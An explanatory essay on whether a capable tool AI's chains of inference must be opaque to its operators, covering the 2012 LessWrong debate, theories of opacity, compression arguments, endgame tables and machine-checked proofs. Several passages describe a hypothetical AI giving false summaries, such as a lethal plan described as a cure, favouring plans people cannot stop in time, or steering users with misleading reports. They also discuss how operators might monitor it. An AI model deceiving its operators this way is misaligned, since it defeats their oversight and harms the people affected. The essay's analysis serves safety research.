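# Must a highly capable AI's long chains of inference be opaque to its human operators?

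## What is the objection, and where did it come from?

A tool AI is an artificial intelligence system that works out plans or answers, displays them, and leaves the acting to people. The idea appeals to many who worry about powerful AI, because a person, here called the operator, decides whether to act on what the system proposes. This safeguard depends on the operator's judgment, so it offers little protection if the operator approves a plan without being able to tell why it should work or what else it will bring about.

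Operators' ability to judge a very capable system's plans depends largely on whether they can follow its chain of inference, the steps that lead from data to a conclusion. A chain is opaque if operators, with the time and help they have, cannot follow why its steps lead to the conclusion. Some critics of tool AI have assumed that any very capable system would be opaque. Others think opacity depends on how the system is built. The disagreement goes back to a few 2012 posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk.

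### Karnofsky's proposal

Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities, about the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of AI more intelligent than humans and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why he would not recommend the Institute. He complained, among other things, that it assumed an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason across all fields, would be an agent pursuing a goal of its own. He thought a tool would be far safer, and that most software already worked as one.

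Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one in a form the user can easily understand. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that would also score well. Programmers can replace the execution step with a display wherever they can separate it from the calculation.

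He wrote that a tool AGI "would allow transparent views into the AGI's reasoning and predictions", and that its users would have no reason to fear deliberate deception. In his account, such a program has no overarching "want", so it would have no motive to deceive them. It might still make ordinary errors, such as misinterpreting a question and ranking the wrong option first.

The proposal was about a year old by then. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* and the emails that followed, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already argued about an AI that would only report. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Institute, worried about what such a system might do while calculating its answer. Karnofsky replied with a two-line program. The first line computes a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and the second prints it. Nearly all the difficulty is in the function that makes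 the prediction. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a post that reprinted this part of the essay for separate discussion, recalled Tallinn's complaint that the function was too convenient a rug to sweep details under.

Google Maps is also weaker support for the promise of transparency than it first appears. The route map shows a driver what will happen if he follows the directions, and he can compare it with what he knows of the roads. It does not show him the calculation, which would mean nothing to most drivers. The map works because its designers knew in advance what drivers need to see. A system that answers questions in any field has no such standard display. Somebody, or the system itself, has to work out how to present each plan, whether for a vaccine or a tax reform, so that a person can judge it.

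### The critics' replies

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, began from that difficulty in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagined people asking a superintelligent tool AI to prevent human suffering. He expected it to return a long list of plans, full of variations on mass killing and lobotomy, rather than a simple choice between killing everybody and curing all diseases. The good plans might not appear on the list at all. He did not count this as a failure of the tool approach, because the operators would see from the list that the system had misunderstood them, and after a few corrections something acceptable might come near the top.

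An efficient plan would consist of items such as implementing a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, or it might be just a sequence of commands to type. No item would be labelled "kill all humans". The operators can read each item, but they cannot see whether the whole sequence ends in cures or in deaths. For that they depend on the system's own summary, and Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise "is nearly the entirety of the problem".

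The designers have to specify what makes a summary good. Suppose they say that a summary is good if people in the future would agree that it was. Depending on how they define "agree", the top-rated plan could then be one to kill everyone, summarised as a plan to cure everyone, or one to take over the world and rewire human minds until they approve of the summary. If the designers instead try to define a good summary objectively, the system will sacrifice whatever they leave out of the definition. Armstrong's examples of things they might forget were human autonomy and dealings with genuine equals. The rule for summarising now plays the role that the goal plays in an agent, and a mistake in it is about as dangerous.

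People cannot solve this problem by having the system produce sample summaries and picking the best, because they do not know what is being summarized. They could train the system on toy problems whose answers they know, but accuracy there does not guarantee accuracy about plans that affect the whole future of the species. Armstrong thought spot-checks were better than nothing but not much of a security measure.

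He also argued that a tool AI would rank plans highly if nobody would want to stop them until it was too late. A plan that starts by killing named individuals one after another would rank low, because people would grow suspicious after the second death and stop following it. This argument assumes that the system scores a plan by what would happen once people had read it, and commenters under Armstrong's post questioned that assumption. One held that a tool reports which plans would score highest if somebody carried them out, whether or not anyone would accept them. Another observed that favoring plans people will accept could also help the operators, since a plan to kill all humans is a poor plan if no operator will agree to it.

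Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Institute, answered separately in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He listed four components of the proposed system that nobody had said how to build: one that grasps what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without trying every possible action, and one that explains the result to the user. His first example for the last component states the worry over opacity most directly. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, recommends moving a pawn, and the user asks why. The answer is a search tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, each ending in a position that a formula has scored. His other example was a system that recommends a DNA sequence because it codes for a protein that cures cancer. People could not verify even that the protein would fold into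 the shape the system predicted.

The full record of Deep Blue's search is useless as an explanation of its moves, but a shorter explanation could still exist. Chess teachers often give short reasons for good moves. Yudkowsky's discussion of the Rubik's Cube offers a partial answer to this point. A computer can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns will do to a cube. Even so, by his account, researchers needed fifteen years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves to solve and another fifteen to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer, and they still could not compute the shortest solution for each. A planner that cannot examine every option takes shortcuts, and these partly determine the plan it finds. An honest explanation of why it chose one plan over another may therefore include facts about the search that have little to do with the plan's merits.

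Yudkowsky expected that after a dozen answers they had to take on faith, the designers would simply add a requirement that plans be understandable. He thought this would create new problems, and borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that there is none, that he will soon die, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The report is easy to understand, but it leads the patient to kill himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers reward the system for good outcomes instead of accurate explanations, it may produce a false statement that steers people toward whatever it scores as good. If they reward it for making people happy, it may persuade people to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain. He objected that "understandable" is an English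 word, and that somebody would have to turn it into mathematics before a machine could aim at it.

Other criticisms of tool AI are unrelated to opacity. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), a retrospective on the debate, also covers a reply by the writer Gwern, who argued that AIs confined to pure computation in support of humans would be less intelligent and less efficient. That may be a good reason to expect people to build agents, but it doesn't settle whether operators could read a tool AI's reasoning.

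### The comment that questioned the assumption

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that Karnofsky had imagined a system more transparent and less powerful than the one Armstrong was attacking. The commenter wrote that much of the objection relied on "vast chains of inferences in its plans that are completely opaque to human operators". Armstrong had built opacity into his example without arguing for it. The commenter then offered three ways to avoid the opacity.

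One proposal was to have the system store what it knows in a form that people can read. According to the commenter, many AI systems of the day did this, and their developers could inspect and debug the inferences. The standard example is expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists have written. Another proposal was to record an inner monologue. Human brains have one, so a design that closely imitated the brain could expose its monologue to outside monitoring. The nearest thing anyone has built is the "chain of thought" that some present-day systems write for themselves before answering. The last proposal was to use weaker systems as intermediaries. People would monitor an AI they can understand, that AI would monitor a more capable one, and so on.

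The commenter conceded that monitoring might become proportionally harder as systems grew more complex and faster, but saw no reason why the same kind of automatic optimisation that makes the systems capable could not also make monitoring possible. The commenter also granted that agents could be just as transparent as tools, but thought transparency mattered more for a tool, whose whole purpose is to inform someone.

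This reply to Armstrong half succeeds. His legible but baffling list of commands concerns the plan, whereas the commenter's remedies concern the inference behind it. But the two are connected. Operators need a summary only because they cannot follow the reasoning that links the commands to their outcome, and if they could follow it, they would notice a false summary. The commenter also offered little evidence, naming no system that was both highly capable and readable, and did not explain how a weaker AI would catch a stronger one's mistakes. In 2012 nobody could have done much better, since no highly capable general system existed to test these ideas on.

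### The argument in steps

Nobody in the exchange set the objection out formally. The version below draws on what Armstrong and Yudkowsky wrote and makes explicit the assumption that the commenter attributed to them.

1. Plans that go well beyond what people could devise rest on long chains of inference.
2. Operators cannot follow chains of that length.
3. Operators cannot judge a plan if they cannot follow the chain of inference behind it.
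4. No design for a highly capable system avoids this.

The operators of any highly capable tool AI must therefore accept its plans without being able to verify them, and the human check that made tool AI attractive is ineffective.

This version of the argument is stronger than anything Armstrong or Yudkowsky committed himself to. Armstrong thought proper programming was the only defence, which implies that it might work, and Yudkowsky spoke of hidden difficulties, not impossibility. The strong version is still the one to examine, because a conclusion that uses "must" or "necessarily" depends on premise 4, which is a claim about every possible design. A single system would refute that claim, but only if it were both highly capable and possible for its operators to follow.

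Much also depends on what "cannot" means in premise 2. It may mean that operators cannot follow the chain in practice, with the time, training and software they now have, or that they could not follow it even in principle, by any means. Yudkowsky's chess example supports the practical reading, since a person could follow any one line in Deep Blue's tree and fails to follow the whole tree only because it has billions of lines. The commenter's proposal to use weaker AIs is meant to change what is possible in practice, so it counts against the premise only if "cannot" has the practical meaning.

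Premise 3 is open to doubt for a different reason. A person who could never have solved a hard sudoku can check the finished grid in a minute, without knowing how the solver reached it. Real-world plans are seldom as easy to check, but the example shows that judging a result and following the reasoning behind it are separate abilities.

### Four sources of opacity

The people who used the word "opaque" in the 2012 exchange often had different obstacles in mind. Readers can fail to understand a chain of inference for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

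The obstacle in Yudkowsky's chess example is length. Every step is a legal move that a child could check, but there are too many steps to check them all. More time, assistants to divide up the work, or a shorter argument for the same conclusion would help.

A chain may also take a form that people cannot read. Commenters under Armstrong's post debated this using the example of spam filters. One cited a filter that learns from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam, and called it transparent because people know how the method works and what to adjust, even if the individual numbers may mean little to an observer. Another replied that most available methods were worse. A support vector machine, which sorts items by drawing a boundary between categories, finds that boundary by well-understood mathematics, but the boundary itself can be "unspeakably complicated". Both commenters had a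 point, since people can completely understand the procedure that produced a system and still have no idea why the system classified a particular message as it did.

A third obstacle is unfamiliar concepts, which a readable format does not remove. A physician in 1800 could read every sentence of a modern article on gene regulation in his own language and learn almost nothing, because he would need an education first. An AI that worked out new concepts might put its operators in the same position, and how much they struggled would depend on whether anyone could teach them.

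The remaining source of opacity is an account that differs from the real computation. Armstrong's extreme example is a plan to kill everyone that is summarised as a cure. Such an account can be short, well written and made up of familiar ideas, so operators may wrongly believe they have followed the system's reasoning. It need not involve deceit. People often give sincere reasons for a decision that had other causes, and a recorded inner monologue, human or artificial, could be inaccurate in the same way. Of the four sources, this is the hardest for the commenter's second remedy to address, because operators who read a monologue still have to find out whether it matches what the system computed.

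### Some terms for present-day systems

Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed in 2011 about how people would build a general AI. Karnofsky expected them to understand intelligence first and then write the algorithm themselves, as he believed they had done for chess. If that had happened, at least the programmers could have explained what each part of the program was for. The most capable general systems of 2026 were built differently.

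A neural network is a program that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through multiplications and additions, with simple fixed operations in between. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, and a large network has billions or more. Engineers start with random parameters and run an automatic training procedure, which compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs, changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The engineers know the procedure in full, much as the commenter knew how a support vector machine finds its boundary, but the procedure doesn't give them an explanation of what any parameter means.

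A network calculates in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers that the previous one produced, so a network with a hundred layers carries out at least a hundred steps in order between input and output.

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then selects one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. People can read the tokens as they appear, but between one token and the next the network works entirely with long lists of numbers.

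## Can reasoning be beyond human understanding in principle?

The strong version of the objection to tool AI holds only if there is reasoning that people could not follow even in principle and highly capable systems depend on it. Several writers have tried to show that such reasoning exists, some with mathematical proofs.

### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers of science came to the question through computer simulations, which perform far more calculations than anyone could check. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque to X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know them all. The relevant elements are those that bear on whether the result is justified.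 They vary with the reader, since one mathematician may need to see a proof step that another finds too trivial to write down.

Both definitions mention a knower, so the same proof can be opaque to a student, clear to her teacher, and clear to the student later. Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" sometimes for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the humans who deal with it. On Humphreys's definitions, opacity is always a relation between the two, so a claim that a system is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies to whom.

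Essential opacity also depends on what counts as part of the operator's nature. People read slowly and live for about eighty years, and training won't change that much. Their education, colleagues and software are not part of their nature in the same way, and a good assistant program may let an operator follow reasoning they could not follow alone.

Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque, but for a practical reason: the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. He also granted that the opacity might not last. Scientists often simulate because nobody has an exact formula that solves their equations. If mathematicians found one, he wrote, the opacity of the link between the model and its application would disappear. The old simulation would be as hard to follow as before, but nobody would need to follow it.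 So even when one way of reaching a conclusion is essentially opaque, people may find an easier way to reach it.

Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, disagreed with Humphreys about speed. Every calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards. The trouble is size, because checking a long program line by line might take more than a lifetime. Creel also thought that "transparency" covered three kinds of knowledge, and that a person can have any one of them without the others:

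- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm, or general procedure, a program carries out. Climate modellers lose it when they add "kludges", local fixes that keep the model running but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists who knew perfectly well what two standard software packages were meant to calculate found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results.
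- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody would discover this by reading the code.

An engineer who has a small neural network's parameters and input can trace the response of every unit. Creel points out that the engineer may still not know what procedure the network has learned, or how much each unit contributed to the result. As with Deep Blue's search, a complete record of the computation is not enough for understanding, and it may not be necessary either. An operator who suspects a corrupted input needs to know about that run, but does not need a theory of the whole system.

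### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Creel thought some opacity could not be removed in practice. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy made the stronger claim that some decisions of a superintelligent system could not be explained even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. Taken literally, the definitions almost coincide. They differ mostly in whether they emphasize the AI's failure to produce a usable explanation or people's failure to grasp an exact one.

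His main example is a neural network that approves or refuses loans using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and every weight in the network would be exact but useless. Citing only the two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

Yampolskiy generalises this by comparing explanation with lossless compression, which shortens a file so that the original can be recovered exactly. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten them all. If a decision, together with the data and the model behind it, corresponds to a string that cannot be shortened, it has no exact explanation simpler than itself. The argument assumes that a good explanation has to preserve everything that went into the decision. It also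 shows only that some strings cannot be shortened, and Yampolskiy gives no evidence that the decisions of actual AI systems correspond to such strings.

Yampolskiy also argues from mathematical proof. Ideally, he thinks, an explanation proves that the decision was correct, as when a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Proofs can be too long for anyone to check. Kurt Gödel also proved that if a machine could list the axioms of a consistent system for arithmetic, some true statements of arithmetic can't be proved in that system. Yampolskiy likens decisions to statements and explanations to proofs, and infers that some decisions are fundamentally unexplainable.

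This last step confuses why a system chose something with why the choice is right. Any choice that a computer has made can be explained exactly, however tediously, from the record of the computation that produced it. Gödel's theorem may prevent anyone, including the AI, from proving the choice correct from given axioms. In that case, the AI must have chosen on other grounds, such as evidence or a rule of thumb, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from reporting them.

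Yampolskiy concedes that people belong in theory to the same class of computing device as a superintelligence, "given infinite time", and would fail to keep up only in practice. The practical barrier could still be permanent, since nobody has infinite time. He also concedes that an AI could confine itself to decisions it can explain, but objects that it would then make worse decisions, perhaps dangerously so. This objection is a reason to expect opaque systems wherever people want the best performance available. It would show that every highly capable system must be opaque only if the restriction made high capability impossible, and he doesn't estimate how much performance would be lost.

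### Processes without a shortcut

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram described a different obstacle. He called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by carrying out its steps. His best-known example, Rule 30, updates every cell in a row of black and white cells at once. At each step, a cell takes its left neighbour's previous colour if the cell and its right neighbour were both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. From a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern so irregular that Wolfram found no shortcut to the colour of the middle cell at a distant step.

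Mathematicians can prove that some computations allow no large shortcut. Wolfram went much further and proposed that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is irreducible, meaning it has no such shortcut, but this is unproven. If he is right, a capable AI's reasoning, or the part of the world its plan affects, may well be irreducible.

But irreducibility limits prediction, which usually isn't what operators lack. Rule 30 is about as transparent as a process can be in Creel's sense. Anyone can learn the algorithm in a minute and check each step by hand. People can also prove things about it without running it. For example, black can spread by only one cell per tick, so after 1,000 ticks a cell 1,001 places from the start must still be white. Operators who need to know only that a plan stays within certain bounds might get a similar guarantee about a process that nobody can predict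 in detail.

If the world is irreducible, meaning that nobody can foresee a plan's effects without simulating them, then the AI has to simulate them too, and its advantage is that it does so faster. Its whole reason for a conclusion would be that it ran the simulation many times and observed the results. The operators could understand that reason even if they could not repeat the simulations.

### Counting the explanations

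Shrisha Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) formalizes the compression argument. Rao treats an AI system as a function f, a rule that assigns an output to every input. The Kolmogorov complexity of f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. An explanation is a second function, g, that approximates f and that people can interpret. Rao counts g as interpretable if K(g) is at most some limit k.

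Rao's central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. The complexity of f would then be no greater than that of g, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem nearly restates the definition of K, and its interest depends on how many functions are too complex for a short explanation.

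A small case shows that nearly all of them are. Suppose a system answers yes or no to questions described by 10 bits. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. A function is a list of 1,024 answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. Now suppose that an explanation is a string of at most 500 bits in some language chosen in advance. The number of such strings is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰¹ − 1.

Each string can specify at most one function, so the share of functions with an exact explanation of this length is below 2⁵⁰¹ ÷ 2¹⁰²⁴ = 2⁻⁵²³, or less than one in 10¹⁵⁷. This limit applies whatever language the explanations are written in, though the choice of language affects which functions have one.

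At this size the result doesn't prevent understanding, because a patient reader could use the full list of 1,024 answers, which fits on a page or two. With 40 bits of input, the list has about 1.1 trillion entries, and nearly every function has no exact description much shorter than the list. The list would take up as much storage as 23 billion words of ordinary text. Someone who read 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day for eighty years, would read about seven billion. Four people could read it between them, but none of them would know all of it. Such functions are essentially opaque to any single person, so they are examples of things beyond human understanding.

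Most functions have no short explanation even if an explanation only has to give the right answer for three quarters of the inputs. Rao's method shows that in the 10-bit case, explanations of at most 150 bits achieve this for fewer than one function in ten billion. Rao states the result for explanations nearly as long as the full list of answers, but it is false at that length. An explanation can list 800 of the 1,024 answers and give all the remaining inputs whichever answer is more common among them. This takes 801 bits plus a short fixed instruction, and it is wrong for at most 112 inputs, about 11%. Rao's proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the list.

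### Learned systems are not random functions

The count covers every possible function, including vast numbers that no one would ever build, and training does not pick one of them at random. If the correct answers formed a random list, a system trained on 1,000 of the 1,024 would still have only an even chance of getting each of the other 24 right. A system that does well on cases it never saw in training must have found regularities, and those regularities make a shorter description possible.

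A trained network is far from a random function, as a rough calculation shows. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 billion bits. A complete list of answers for inputs of only 1,000 bits would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So even though almost all functions have no short explanation, it doesn't follow that this AI has none. But 16 billion bits is still equal to two billion characters, or roughly two thousand thick books. The regularities a network has learned may take a page to describe, a library, or something in between, and we can't tell which from the counting argument.

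Kolmogorov complexity does not help much, since no general method can compute it. Finding a shorter program for a network's function proves that the function is simpler than people thought, but a failed search does not prove that no shorter program exists. Rao's theorem is true of every system, but applying it to a particular one requires knowing that the system's complexity is above the limit of human understanding.

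Length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. For Rao, complexity corresponds to the mental effort that understanding requires. A telephone directory is long but easy to use, while Rule 30 can be stated in two sentences and its discoverer could not summarise the behaviour it produces. Yampolskiy himself quotes José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague as saying that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not the difficulty of understanding it.

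### Explaining one decision, or explaining it roughly

Operators usually want to know why a system recommends a particular plan, rather than what it would do with every possible input. That question can have an exact answer that leaves out most of the system. Suppose Yampolskiy's loan system were a simple points scheme. Approval requires 100 points, an applicant's income and repayment record earn her 130, and the other 98 facts together could never take away more than 20. Her income and repayment record therefore guaranteed approval, whatever the other facts were. That explanation is short and completely true, even though the other facts did affect her score.

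It works because the scheme has a simple structure. A random function of 10 bits has no such structure. Suppose someone wants to give the reason for one of its answers without mentioning four of the bits. There are 210 ways to choose the four. For each choice, the 15 other settings of those bits must all give the same answer as the actual one, which has a probability of 1 in 32,768. The chance that any choice works is therefore less than 1 in 150, so the reason nearly always has to mention at least seven bits. Asking about a single decision is thus a good reply to Yampolskiy only where a system's behaviour has structure that people can use.

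Rao also proves that an explanation of a system's behaviour near a single input never needs to be more complex than an equally accurate explanation of the whole system. He claims that the complexity of these local explanations grows only very slowly as the neighbourhood around the input gets larger. But his proof of this omits the bits needed to record the system's different outputs in different parts of the neighbourhood, so it holds only where the output hardly changes. Rao therefore has not shown that local explanations are always easy, though they are often easier than explanations of the whole system.

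Operators might also settle for an approximate explanation. Rao's central theorem permits this, since it only requires a much simpler explanation to differ from the system on at least one input, which could be one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Yampolskiy's definitions rule out approximations because they require complete accuracy, a standard few human explanations would meet. A physician who tells a patient that an antibiotic will kill the bacteria leaves out nearly all the biochemistry, but has usually told him enough to decide whether to take it.

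Whether an approximation is enough depends on which cases it gets wrong. Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error. An explanation of a tool AI's planning that was right about 999 plans and wrong about one would have a low average error, but it could still lead to disaster if the one were Armstrong's plan to kill everyone, described as a cure. Approximations therefore answer the impossibility claims where mistakes are small, or where operators know which cases the explanation doesn't cover. They don't solve the problem of rare disasters, which was the original worry of tool AI's critics.

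Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. His result does not rule out regulation that gives up one of the three, for example by restricting capabilities so that a system stays simple enough to explain, or by accepting a stated margin of error.

### Mate in 549

Some individual decisions have no known short explanation, even in a domain with simple rules. The clearest examples come from chess. An endgame table lists every possible position with a small number of pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from all the checkmates. It marks every position from which a player can give checkmate in one move, then every position in which all the opponent's moves lead to a marked position, and so on until none are left to mark. For each position, the finished table gives the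 result with perfect play and the number of moves it takes.

In 2012 the Lomonosov tables, which cover positions with up to seven pieces, revealed a forced mate in 549 moves. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), White has a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight, besides the kings. Six moves in, White promotes the pawn to a knight, although a queen is normally far stronger. The play after that is harder, because White needs an answer to every defence Black might try, and even one line runs to more than a thousand moves, counting both sides. The news site Chessdom, describing a closely related record of 545 moves, judged that no human could win the position against a modern program without the tables.

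White can force mate, and a player with the tables can find the right move at every turn. The tables show the number of moves to mate after each alternative, which is a kind of reason for choosing a move but doesn't help the player find the next one without them. A grandmaster who plays through the moves can explain the purpose of most of them little better than a beginner can.

None of Creel's kinds of transparency is obviously missing. The algorithm fits into a paragraph, programmers can read the code, and people know what machines ran it. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, a later set of seven-piece tables took exactly five months on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory. The example also counts against program length as a measure of what people can understand. The Lomonosov tables take up about 140 terabytes, but a short program can regenerate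 them all, so they are simple by Kolmogorov's measure. That measure ignores the months of computing needed to get from the short rules of chess to the answer about this position.

Nobody has found a short explanation of the 549 moves, but the example doesn't show that none exists. Length alone does not rule one out. The longest forced win with five pieces takes 115 moves, in the ending of two knights against a pawn. Alexey Troitsky analysed that ending deeply by hand, and André Chéron extended his work. According to ChessBase, the tables later confirmed much of what they had found. Somebody may yet find ideas that make the seven-piece ending intelligible, perhaps by extracting them from a machine and teaching them to players.

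The chains also don't have to keep growing at the old rate. The longest known mate takes 115 moves with five pieces, 262 with six and 549 with seven, and people speculated that eight pieces would push the record beyond 1,000. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed all the eight-piece endings without pawns, found a longest win of 584 moves. He counts moves until the win becomes simple, not until mate. By that count, the extra piece added 67 moves to the seven-piece record of 517, which he and Yakov Konoval announced in 2006.

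## Can people trust a conclusion they can check but not follow?

A player with the endgame tables can win the 549-move ending without understanding it, if he has good reason to trust the tables. According to the third premise of the objection to tool AI, operators cannot judge a plan without following the inference behind it, so they could not rely on a plan in a similar way. Mathematicians have argued about a similar premise since the 1970s, when computers first produced proofs too long for them to read. In 2026 AI systems began to produce hundreds of proofs that few people, if any, can follow.

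### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. If she tries dividing by each prime in order, she will need 169 divisions to find that 1,009 works. If somebody gives her the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, she can confirm it with one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, extra information that lets her check an answer without repeating the search that found it. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no publicly known method would let ordinary computers recover those primes from their product in a lifetime.

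The source of a certificate doesn't affect whether it is valid. The factors could come from a liar or from a machine that nobody understands, and their product would be the same. A certificate supports only one particular claim, though. The factors 1,009 and 1,013 prove that 1,022,117 is not prime, but they don't prove that it has no other factors unless the reader also knows that both are prime.

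Another common kind of certificate is a satisfying assignment, a choice of true or false for each of many variables that meets every condition on a list. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used such lists of conditions to settle how far one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on red or blue before some Pythagorean triple has to be all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The colouring can go as far as 7,824, and the certificate for this is a list of 7,824 colours. A computer can check in a moment that every triple contains both colours.

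It is impossible to get to 7,825, but no single colouring can prove this, because all 2⁷⁸²⁵ of them must be shown to fail. The researchers had a supercomputer divide the colourings into cases and rule out whole groups at a time, which took about two days on 800 processors. The resulting proof filled 200 terabytes. A program can check every step, but the proof doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825.

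Producing an example is usually enough to prove that something exists, but proving that nothing of a certain kind exists may take an enormous argument. Operators who want to confirm that a plan has no disastrous side effects therefore often need the harder kind of proof.

Most computer scientists believe that finding a satisfying assignment must sometimes take much longer than checking one, though nobody has proved it. The size of the gap is also in doubt. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which holds that in the hardest cases, the time needed to find an assignment grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the disproof is right, finding an assignment is easier than most experts assumed, but it may still take far longer than checking one.

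### Proofs too long to read

The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They drew up a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer showed that a map containing it could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five. The calculations took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could have repeated them by hand.

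The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check each step, but nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. They accepted that part on evidence that the computer worked and was running the right program, much as a physicist accepts the result of an experiment. Tymoczko compared them to imaginary Martians who come to accept results simply because their greatest mathematician, Simon, says they are true. He thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form as an appeal to Simon, and is more respectable only because we have evidence about how reliable computers are.

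Paul Teller replied the following year that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken had used a new method of checking but had not changed the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, who also replied that year, questioned whether even the method was new. They argued that a mathematician who does a long calculation on paper also relies on experience, because he trusts his arithmetic and memory on the basis of their past reliability.

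Teller's distinction seems right, so the question becomes which ways of checking are reliable. Human reading is less reliable than Tymoczko's account suggests. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof, soon gave up, and wrote a simpler one, which also needed a computer. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, was also hard to check. According to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express, referees worked on it for years but could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

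In 2005, Georges Gonthier rewrote the simpler proof of the four-colour theorem, including the parts that people had done by hand, so that a general-purpose program called Coq could check every step. Sceptics then had to trust Coq and Gonthier's statement of the theorem, instead of software written specially for colouring maps. The statement needs some care. For example, it can't count countries that touch only at a point as neighbours, because then a pie cut into five slices would need five colours.

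### What is left to trust

Proof assistants such as Coq and Lean check proofs that people or AI systems write in a formal language. In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. For instance, a proof of "if A then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each piece of a proof has the form that the next piece requires. This check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, or on how complicated or untrustworthy the finder was. A mistake or a trick leaves pieces that don't fit, so the kernel rejects the proof.

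The kernel itself could have a bug. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Readers also have to make sure that the proof adds no axioms and doesn't contain the word "sorry", which authors use in Lean to mark a gap they intend to fill later. Software can look for both.

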